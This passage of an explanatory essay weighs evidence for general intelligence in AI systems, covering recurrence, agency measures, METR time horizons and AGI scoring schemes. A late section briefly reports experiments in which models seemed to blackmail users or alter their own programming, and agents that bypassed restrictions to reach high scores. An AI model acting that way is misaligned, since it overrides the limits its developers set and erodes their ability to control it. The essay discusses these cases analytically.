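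Lee also tested commercial models on documents in which five people keep swapping rooms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically used 3,092 tokens of reasoning for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, which is about 30 tokens per swap at every length. At 1,000 swaps, three of the ten models, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, got all five documents right by reasoning alone. Two got four right, one got one, and four got none. Five documents are a small sample, and in one of them everybody ended up where they started, so a model could get it right by answering that nobody had moved.

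In practice, written reasoning is weakened because each step inherits the errors of earlier steps. In an example from *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a model had to swap the second and third numbers in 1 3 4 2 5. It wrote 1 4 2 3 5 instead of 1 4 3 2 5, then continued from the wrong list. A model that gets 99.9% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. In *When Context Changes* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the current state of a system from a long log in which some operations had no effect. With reasoning set to high, it answered 9 of 40 questions correctly, but it answered all 40 correctly when given a snapshot of the current state instead.

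### Loops inside the network and around it

Written reasoning is one of three ways to add recurrence to a transformer.

| Where the loop is | What comes back as input | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The tokens the model has written | The reasoning fills up the context |
| Inside the network | The network's internal activity | People can't read it |
| In the scaffold | Whatever the software keeps, such as notes and tool results | The software may drop something the model needs |

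In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model with 3.5 billion weights that runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. More repetitions made the model much better at reasoning tasks, though they describe it as a proof of concept. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes a related method, Coconut, which feeds the network's internal state back in where the next token would normally go. The internal state can carry far more information than a token, because it consists of thousands of numbers, while a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits.

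A loop that always runs the same number of times doesn't escape the limit on a single pass, because it is equivalent to a deeper network in which some layers are identical. Consistent with this, *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) cites a finding that a shallow transformer run several times does nearly as well on arithmetic and reasoning as an ordinary one with the same total depth. Tracking cups through sequences of any length requires the number of repetitions to grow with the length of the sequence. The looped language models that research groups had released by October 2026 were small, with 1 to 3.5 billion weights according to *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), so they provide little evidence about the strongest systems.

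A design can also look recurrent without gaining much computational power from it. State-space models such as Mamba carry a running state from each token to the next, as a recurrent network does. But Merrill and colleagues proved that the usual versions update this state so simply that a shallow circuit can calculate the result of the whole sequence at once, which places these models in TC0 too. In experiments, a simple recurrent network with a single layer learned to combine rearrangements, while state-space models and transformers with a fixed number of layers did not.

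When the loop is in the scaffold, results depend heavily on what the software feeds back to the model. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which gpt-oss, one of OpenAI's open models, had to carry out a long calculation through 196 tool calls, each dependent on the ones before. The model could do this when the software returned its reasoning at every turn. It failed without that reasoning or when the same text came back labelled as an ordinary message, usually within the first 24 calls. This resembles the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 and suggests that models learn in training to use their reasoning in one particular format.

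Repetition alone may add very little. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that a scaffold's score fell from 57.5% to 51.75% when the model lost a tool for private thinking, but only to 56.75% when it could no longer revise its answers. The second drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

A scaffold can also take over the recurrent part completely. Lee had models read the room-swap documents 50 lines at a time and list the swaps, while a simple program applied them in order. All seven models he tested this way at every length got every document right, including some that had failed on all five of the longest documents when working alone. But the program can only combine rearrangements, and a conventional text-matching program could read the documents just as well. The combined system's score is therefore good evidence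 that the models can read single events, but no evidence that they can keep track of many.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, researchers at Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network with recurrence modelled on the brain. It has 27 million weights and two modules that feed into each other, one for slow planning and one for fast, detailed computation. An outer loop feeds the network's answer back into it for refinement until the network signals that it has finished. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles after training on only about 1,000 tasks.

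In ARC Prize's tests, HRM scored 32% on puzzles that are not public and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize staff then changed one part of the system at a time to find the source of its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the two-speed design mattered very little, since a plain transformer of the same size, with the rest of the system unchanged, came within about 5 percentage points. The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing one refinement instead of none raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight roughly doubled it.

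Most of that gain came from using the loop in training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds of refinement but tested with only one still scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with a single round. The loop seems to have helped mainly by producing better weights, and much less by allowing more computation on hard puzzles.

HRM's success also depended on training on the puzzles it would face. When ARC Prize trained it only on the worked examples from the test puzzles, leaving out the other 560 tasks, it still scored 31% on the public set. Its competence is very narrow despite its brain-like design, because it identifies each puzzle by a code learned in training and can't attempt a puzzle whose code it has never seen.

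The later Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, is even smaller. It replaces HRM's two modules with one network of about 7 million weights, applied repeatedly. ARC Prize gave it the first-place paper award for 2025 and lists its scores as about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Since the simpler design did better, HRM's hierarchy probably wasn't important. But *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that a substantial part of the score came from running the network on many altered copies of each puzzle and taking a majority vote. Both models show that a loop can make a small network much better at one kind of puzzle, but neither is close to general intelligence.

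### Feedback and difficult images

The brain's feedback connections seem to contribute to performance. Kar et al. (2019) tested people, monkeys and AlexNet, an image-recognition network without feedback, on 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. They picked out 266 challenge images, which the monkeys recognised much better than AlexNet did, and 149 control images, which both recognised about equally well. They recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and measured how soon they could identify the object from the activity there as accurately as the monkeys did.

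The cortex took about 115 milliseconds to solve control images and 145 to solve challenge images. It started responding equally early to both kinds, so slower input can't explain the delay. Networks without feedback predicted about half of the variation in the earliest responses but less than 20% in the later ones, when many of the challenge images were being solved. Extra rounds of processing through feedback would explain both results.

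Timing is only indirect evidence, but Kar and DiCarlo later intervened on the brain by inactivating part of the prefrontal cortex in monkeys, according to *Towards a more general understanding of the algorithmic utility of recurrent connections*. The monkeys became much worse at recognising images that the temporal cortex takes longer to identify, but hardly any worse at those it identifies quickly.

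Feedback may not be the only way to get these results. Kar et al. found that very deep networks without feedback and shallower networks with feedback both predicted the late responses better than AlexNet-like networks did. They concluded that extra layers and recurrence may be functionally equivalent. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared 15 networks with people on images that were partly hidden, cluttered or scrambled. Larger networks were more accurate, and feedback helped no more than additional layers did. These networks may have lacked the right kind of feedback, but so far the evidence from vision suggests that having enough processing steps matters more than having feedback.

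### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) used this equivalence to argue against theories on which consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect each other. Recurrent processing theory, for instance, holds that visual experience requires feedback in the brain. Integrated information theory assigns every system a number, φ, which is always zero for networks without feedback, so the theory implies that no such network is conscious.

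Any recurrent network has a counterpart without feedback that behaves identically. For a task of limited length, the counterpart is easy to build by copying the network once for each time step and connecting each copy to the next. A recurrent network of 1,000 neurons that runs for 100 steps unfolds into 100 layers of 1,000 neurons each. Doerig and colleagues argue that no behavioural experiment could distinguish the two. The unfolded version of a human brain would describe the sound of rain just as the person would. Proponents of a theory that consciousness requires feedback must then either accept that the unfolded brain is conscious, which makes the theory false, or deny it without any possible experimental support, which puts the theory outside science.

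The argument assumes that scientists can't treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness in advance, because the link between the two is what they are trying to find. A defender of these theories can reject this assumption, since measurements inside the two brains would show the difference immediately. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig replied in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (2022) that if consciousness can vary while every report stays the same, people can't trust their own reports of experience, on which integrated information theory bases its axioms. The unfolding argument doesn't affect theories that define consciousness by what a system does. Global workspace theory, for example, requires a system to make information widely available, which a network can do in a single pass.

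The unfolding argument is stronger for general intelligence than for consciousness. If intelligence is judged by competence, an unfolded, feedforward copy of a recurrent network is as intelligent as the original, so recurrence can't be a further requirement. Anyone who counts recurrence as an indicator in its own right, as some checklists for consciousness do, must be assessing something other than competence.

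Recurrence still matters for competence. The unfolding argument, which makes loops dispensable, is compatible with the theorem about TC0, which makes them necessary. The argument allows a larger network for every longer task, while the theorem keeps the network's depth fixed as the task grows. A recurrent network can track five cups through any number of swaps, but a copy unfolded for 1,000 swaps has no layers left for the next one. Doerig and colleagues themselves suggest that brains are recurrent because they have to fit inside a skull.

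A loop in a system is therefore weak evidence of general intelligence, because every model that writes out its reasoning has one, and so does HRM. Having no loop might count heavily against a model that had to answer every question in a single pass, but Astra doesn't work that way. Critics call transformers feedforward, which is true of each pass but not of the system people use, because that system feeds its output back in as input.

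Whether a system has a loop is less informative than how long a task the loop can handle reliably. In Lee's test, every model could write down its reasoning, yet some followed 1,000 swaps without a mistake while Qwen3.5-397B repeated the rooms where everyone had started. Most people would need pencil and paper as an external loop to do the same task.

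## Goal-directed action

In the room-swap test, the document lists every step and the model only has to follow them. A coding agent asked to repair a fault has to choose the steps itself. Suppose an online shop charges tax twice on some orders, and the owner asks an agent to fix it. The agent, a language model in a harness, searches the code, writes a test that reproduces the fault, tries a change, sees the test fail, tries another change and stops when every test passes. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt how they act. The shop's coding agent easily meets this definition. Philosophers and other AI researchers have proposed definitions that rely on different evidence, and it is less clear whether the agent meets some of them.

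### What makes something an agent

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives the example of a chess program, whose behaviour sometimes makes more sense if we assume that it wants to capture the queen. Attributing a goal to a pocket calculator does not help, because there is no state that it keeps seeking out. If we assume that the coding agent wants the tax charged once, we can predict that it will look for the place where the code adds tax and try again if its first repair fails. But bacteria also have goals in this sense, since they reliably avoid harmful substances. This kind of agency is therefore very weak evidence of general intelligence.

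Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a system's behaviour can look purposeful by accident. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left, so a mouse that heads right gets it 70% of the time. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, heading left gets the cheese 70% of the time. With practice, a mouse that wants the cheese will switch to heading left, but one that goes right out of habit won't.

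By this test, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems trained by trial and error the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished system generally isn't, because its behaviour no longer adapts.

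The coding agent's weights are also fixed, but people can tell it about a change in writing, just as they can tell another person. Suppose the owner adds a note that the command for running tests now alters real orders. If the agent stops using the command until it has made a safe copy of the shop, it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. One could object that its rule for turning text into actions stayed the same, but that might also be true of a person already disposed to heed such warnings, so the objection would rule out too much. A more serious worry is that the model has read how programmers respond to common warnings, so a good test would also include changes that nobody has written about.

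Other definitions require the system to have certain internal representations. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the causal definition and adds that an agent must be able to represent how actions relate to outcomes. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model what different actions would lead to as the essential property of agency. If these definitions are right, evidence of agency is partly evidence of a world model, as the theorem by Richens and colleagues also suggests, and the two lines of evidence overlap.

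### Learning what actions are for

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for agency in how a system acquired its behavior. He contrasts the image classifier AlexNet with DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games. AlexNet was trained with supervised learning. Its trainers supplied the correct label after each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. DQN was trained with reinforcement learning, in which the only feedback is a reward, in this case the change in the game score. Each move also affected what DQN saw next, so to play well it had to learn moves that earned no points immediately but made later points possible.

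It did so by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each move, it adjusted the estimate in the direction of this error:

$$R + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. Suppose a move earns no points, its estimated value is 4, the best move in the new state has an estimated value of 10, and γ is 0.9. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, so the estimate for the first move goes up even though it scored nothing. Over many games, these updates raise the estimates for earlier moves that led to a reward.

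Butlin defines an agent as a system whose behaviour results from learning that is sensitive to this kind of usefulness. A program that learns which slot machine pays best doesn't generally qualify, because its choices never change the situation it faces next. Base language models don't qualify either, because their predictions had no effect on the text they saw in training. A system trained by reinforcement learning remains an agent after its weights are frozen, because its outputs still result from that kind of learning. Kenton and colleagues generally conclude that such a system is no longer an agent.

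The coding agent therefore qualifies as an agent if its developers rewarded it for successful repairs after long series of actions, since it then learned to open files because doing so leads to repairs. It does not qualify if they only trained it to copy recordings of another agent's work, even if it types the same commands.

That verdict can't directly affect a claim about competence, because the copy and the original would repair the same faults. Training history can still help predict how a system handles unfamiliar faults. Like the networks that had learned only the shortest taxi routes, a copy trained only on smooth, expert repairs might be unable to recover from a mistake.

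### Degrees of agency

Dung proposes five dimensions of agency and rejects the idea that it is one property that a system either has or lacks. The last column of the table applies these dimensions to the coding agent.

| Dimension | What it covers | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states despite disturbances; at a high level, choosing actions by the expected value of their outcomes | Clearly present at the lower level; the high level depends on what happens inside the model |
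| Autonomy | Becoming active without a prompt; relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Weak, because it waits for a request, although it then works alone |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | Some, because it changes files itself, but not the physical world |
| Planning | Making choices that depend on each other over a long period | Present, at least for the length of a repair |
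| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on reasons for acting | Disputed |

A chatbot without tools scores much lower on efficacy, because it only produces text for a person to act on. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, also score low, but nobody would infer that they are unintelligent. Dung treats agency and intelligence as separate properties but expects long-term planning to correlate closely with general intelligence. Planning is therefore a better indicator of general intelligence than the other dimensions that the coding agent clearly has.

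### A measure based on prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their simplest example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A mouse can see where it is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a possible goal and give its outcomes values. Here, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
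2. For every level of success, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its skill. In this example, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(β × the expected value of the action). If β is 0 the mouse acts at random, and as β grows it makes fewer mistakes.
3. Find the β that best predicts what the mouse does. Here it is log 2, or 0.69, which predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese 80% of the time.
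4. Compare the accuracy of this prediction with that of a random guess.

With n possible actions, the score for a single decision is:

$$\max_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the model of the mouse gave to the action d that the mouse took in situation s. Its average is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the cheese's location would predict its behaviour equally well. A mouse that always went right would score 0, because knowing where the cheese is would not help to predict its behaviour.

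In a grid world with a cliff and wind, the score fell towards zero as the researchers made a player's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the player still played optimally. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, because many other ways of moving would also get there.

The measure depends heavily on the choice of goal. Any system that always responds the same way to the same input can get a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little. For the coding agent, the state of the shop's code would be a better choice. Even then, the score might not show whether the agent wants a working shop or only passing tests. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent's actions affect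 an outcome only through an intermediate result, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that result as towards the outcome. For example, if the agent's work affects the owner's approval only through the test results, the agent will score at least as high for passing tests as for pleasing the owner.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to tell these two causes apart. In one test, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of up to five and build the tallest tower it could. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one reading would typically be off by 0.8 cm, while the average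 of 16 readings would typically be off by 0.2 cm.

The researchers also gave each model the sole task of estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers that the model would build if it estimated every height equally well as part of the larger task. Goal-directedness is the share of the possible improvement over random choices that the model achieved:

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

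If random towers averaged 15 cm, the model's towers 16.5 cm and the simulated ones 17 cm, the score would be (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A clumsy model can score 1 by doing its best, even when a more skilful model scores much less.

Most of the eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All eight measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and started building anyway. GPT-4o could build requested towers almost perfectly but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make up the difference.

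Everitt and colleagues measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to be brief, so a model that takes few readings may be trading accuracy for speed, as people do to save effort. A model could also score low because it failed to see how the parts of the task fit together, though the models' written reasoning suggested that they nearly always saw this. The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, mostly on models from 2024, and left out systems that reason at length because those often invented the environment's responses. The results are therefore weak evidence of how persistent Astra is, but they do show why a low score on a long task can underestimate what a model can do.

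*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) combined behavioural tests with probes. An agent based on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. It made more mistakes in larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

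The key seems to have distracted the agent, perhaps because keys matter in most of the games people write about. Someone who saw only those runs could easily conclude that the agent wanted keys. The probes found a rough internal map of the agent's position and the goal, as well as plans several moves long, and the agent's moves mostly fitted the map. Comparing the moves with the map makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of mistake. If the map puts the goal in the wrong place, a wrong turn may be a sensible attempt to reach it, but if the map is right, the agent has failed to act on it.

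### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. It estimates how long each task takes skilled people, has the agent attempt it, and fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind has the form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, b is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 16 hours and b equal to 1, an agent would complete 80% of four-hour tasks but only 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon measures task length by the time a person needs, and the agent itself may work for much less time.

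METR's January 2026 report *Time Horizon 1.1* gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes, and a correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, at a minimum of 16 hours. METR warns on the same page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than it, including some that the model usually fails. Because there are few very long tasks, one extra success or failure can shift the estimate by many hours. METR also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, and no firmer value for a later model seems to have appeared by early October.

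These results are much better evidence of planning than a high exam score. A task that takes a skilled person two working days has many steps that depend on each other, and an agent has to notice and correct its own mistakes. But most of METR's tasks involve software and have clear criteria for success, which many long human projects lack. An agent that can complete such a task in software may do much worse at running an office. A failure in METR's tests also doesn't show whether the agent lacked the skill or gave up too early, a distinction Everitt and colleagues tried to measure.

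### The oracle reply

In all these tests, someone else sets the goal. Chen and colleagues accept in their Nature comment that language models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But they argue that models "need not initiate goals to count as intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous), and compare them to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when consulted. In their view, people confuse autonomy with intelligence because humans have both, but autonomy matters for moral responsibility, not intelligence.

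Will Conner, a commenter at Daily Nous, found this reply much too short. He suggests that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them adaptively. Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) similarly hold in *Brain in a Vat* that a generally intelligent agent generates its own tasks, guided by a system of values that determines which are worth doing.

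This objection is weaker if forming goals means working out what to do to carry out a request. The coding agent decided to reproduce the fault before trying to repair it, though the owner had not asked for that. Astra had to discover for itself what counted as winning in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Both formed new goals in response to new situations, even though those goals served a larger one set by someone else. If forming goals means starting without any request, it is hard to justify as a condition of intelligence, since an employee who only works on what her manager assigns may still be brilliant at it.

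The oracle also has more in common with an agent than Chen and colleagues suggest. Suppose it could correctly answer any question, including what to do next to reach some goal. A short program could repeatedly ask that question and carry out the answers, and the combination would pursue goals. The oracle lacks something to prompt it and something to carry out its advice, but neither requires much intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition also presupposes an agent, but under it, each answer would count as an action.

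That argument only works if the oracle's answers stay good over a long series of decisions. A model may answer single questions very well and still lose track of a project after a hundred steps. Even someone who thinks intelligence doesn't require agency therefore has good reason to test models as agents. Such tests can reveal planning failures that separate questions may miss, and these failures show a lack of competence in a way that merely waiting for a request doesn't.

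### Goals of a system's own

Another commenter asked whether experiments in which models seemed to blackmail users or alter their own programming showed that models have goals of their own. Someone replied at Daily Nous that chatbots only produce the kind of text that people in such situations would write. That answer is less convincing for agents that can act on computers, and in 2026 several laboratories reported agents that had acted outside their instructions. Most of these agents were working on tests or training tasks, which fits better with agents pursuing their assigned goals too far than with agents choosing new goals on their own. For example, an agent told to get a high score may bypass a restriction that its developers expected it to obey.

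An intermediate possibility is that an agent rewarded for high scores throughout its training comes to seek them even when they no longer serve the task, a goal that nobody meant to give it. The causal test could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could change the task so that breaking the rule no longer helps the agent complete it. If the agent stops breaking the rule, doing so was probably a means to the assigned goal. If it continues, it may have another goal or merely a habit, like the agent that kept collecting useless keys. Either result would be stronger evidence about the agent's safety than about its intelligence, because a system can have a goal of its own and pursue it unintelligently.

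### Bodies and feedback

Some critics think that general intelligence also requires a body. Chen and colleagues reply that people would call a brain in a vat intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner calls the comparison with Hawking illegitimate, since Hawking had a body and, with the help of technology, plenty of agency. He adds that the critics may mean that general intelligence requires adapting to feedback from an environment, rather than having a body as such.

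Ma and colleagues use the brain in a vat to argue the opposite. In the philosopher Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a computer feeds a brain the illusion of an ordinary life. Putnam argued that such a brain couldn't mean real trees by the word "tree", because it has never had contact with one. Ma and colleagues say language models are in the same position, since they connect words only with other words. The researchers had two copies of GPT-4 talk to each other, starting with the remark "It is hot today", and within a few exchanges the copies were stuck in a loop of thanks and good wishes.

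The loop is poor evidence for their diagnosis because developers had trained GPT-4 to be a polite assistant, and neither copy had anything to find out or do. Putnam's argument is also about meaning, not competence. A person whose brain went into a perfect simulation tomorrow could still design a bridge or prove a theorem, whatever her words referred to. Someone who thinks intelligence requires words to refer to real things can still deny that models are intelligent, but their performance is not grounds for denying it.

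Ma and colleagues argue more convincingly that knowledge comes from repeated trial and error as well as reading. The coding agent's work supports this, because the agent found the right repair only after seeing its first attempt fail. But that feedback came from software, so the need for feedback doesn't imply a need for a body in tasks at a screen. It could in physical work, where a system has to cope with weight, friction and things that break, and where a written description of what happened may leave out important details.

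## Scoring schemes that add the evidence up

The best-known scoring scheme, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), also leaves out physical work, excluding motor skills and touch in order to measure only mental abilities. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and scores systems against this standard from 0 to 100%.

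### Ten domains with equal weights

Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by applying factor analysis to human test scores. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities, gave each domain 10 points and divided the points among narrower skills. The scheme is hard to train for because it has no fixed set of questions. A grader tries tasks of each kind and awards the points, so two graders can reach different totals.

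| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put made-up words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
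| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

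The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026. Newer systems would probably score higher in some areas. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means inferring an unstated rule from feedback, whereas Astra does something similar when it plays the ARC-AGI-3 games. But adaptation is worth only 1 point out of 100, so gaining this skill would hardly change the total, even though it is close to the centre of Chollet's definition of intelligence.

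The zero for memory storage depends partly on what counts as the system. Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and search tools "capability contortions", meaning workarounds that hide a missing ability. They argue that these fail on tasks that build up weeks of context, and testers can check whether they do. But many of their sample tasks require only a result. An assistant that had saved notes on a film to a file could describe the plot, and a grader who gave it zero would be assuming that the file isn't part of the assistant.

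The ten scores also overlap. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines the points that GPT-5 lost. Adam Khoja also co-authored the definition. On a visual IQ test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of pictures, so they seem to struggle more with seeing the puzzles than with reasoning about them. GPT-5 lost 2 points for induction, 3 for visual working memory and 5 for perceiving, scanning and reasoning about images. One weakness in vision could therefore account for about 10 of its 43 missing points.

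Khoja and Hiscott write that most of the points missing from the score of 57 out of 100 need only ordinary engineering, while memory storage needs a breakthrough. The score therefore doesn't mean that half the work is done, even though their article describes AI as "already halfway to AGI". Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

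### What averaging assumes

The total is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores. Averaging assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another at a fixed rate, so 10 extra percentage points in mathematics count as much as 10 extra in memory, whatever the system's current scores in the two domains.

Suppose one system scores 80% in nine domains and zero in the tenth, while another scores 50% in all ten. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so it is zero if any score is zero. The minimum is the lowest score. Under both measures, the first system gets zero and the second gets 50%.

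| Rule | Nine domains at 80%, one at zero | All ten at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 72% | 50% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 50% |
| Minimum | 0% | 50% |

The first system is well ahead by one rule and far behind by the other two, although everyone agrees about all twenty scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, warning that a system with a total of 90% but a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits using the lowest score much better than the average they chose.

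However, their definition of AGI is stricter than their scoring. Only a total of 100% counts as AGI, which requires full marks in every domain. Even Khoja's threshold of 95% rules out a score below 50% in any domain, because nine perfect scores and one of 50% average exactly 95%. Below these thresholds, high scores in some domains still offset low scores in others, so the total gives a distorted impression of how close a system is to AGI.

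A rule that forbids compensation can give a very low score to someone who clearly has general intelligence. A brilliant woman who was born deaf might score close to zero in auditory processing, which would bring her geometric mean and minimum close to zero too. The rule is easier to defend for memory storage, because someone who retains nothing new can't learn a job.

### Penalising gaps

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise between these rules. He uses the generalised mean, which for n domain scores sᵢ is:

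$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. Fourati averages the results over every p from −1 to 1, so the final score doesn't depend on a single choice of p.

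In his calculation, GPT-5 starts at 58%, one percentage point above the total in the table, and falls to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and almost zero at p = −0.5. Its combined score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. By the same method, the system with nine domains at 80% and one at zero would get about 30%, and the one with 50% in every domain would get 50%.

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% rather than zero, even though one of its scores is zero, because Fourati replaces zeros with one part in a million so that the formulas don't break down. Using 1% instead would raise the geometric mean to 39% and the combined score from 24% to about 36%. The result therefore depends heavily on a difference that a grader who awards whole points can hardly detect.

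It is also very sensitive to any improvement on a zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its average would rise by only 3 points, to 61%, but by his formula its combined score would jump from 24% to about 55%. That may be right if poor storage limits all the other abilities. The formula can't show whether it does, because raising auditory processing from zero to 30% would affect the score in the same way.

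Fourati can also apply the penalty within domains. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning then drops to 19% because of the zero for adaptation. Its 60% for auditory processing drops to almost zero because it has no score for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. Many people who can't keep a beat would lose most of their auditory score for the same reason.

Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than its 58% to its ARC-AGI-2 results, about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This support is weak because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and because models as small as Claude Haiku 5.5 have since passed 60% on ARC-AGI-2 while scoring close to zero on ARC-AGI-3.

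### Other weights and other domains

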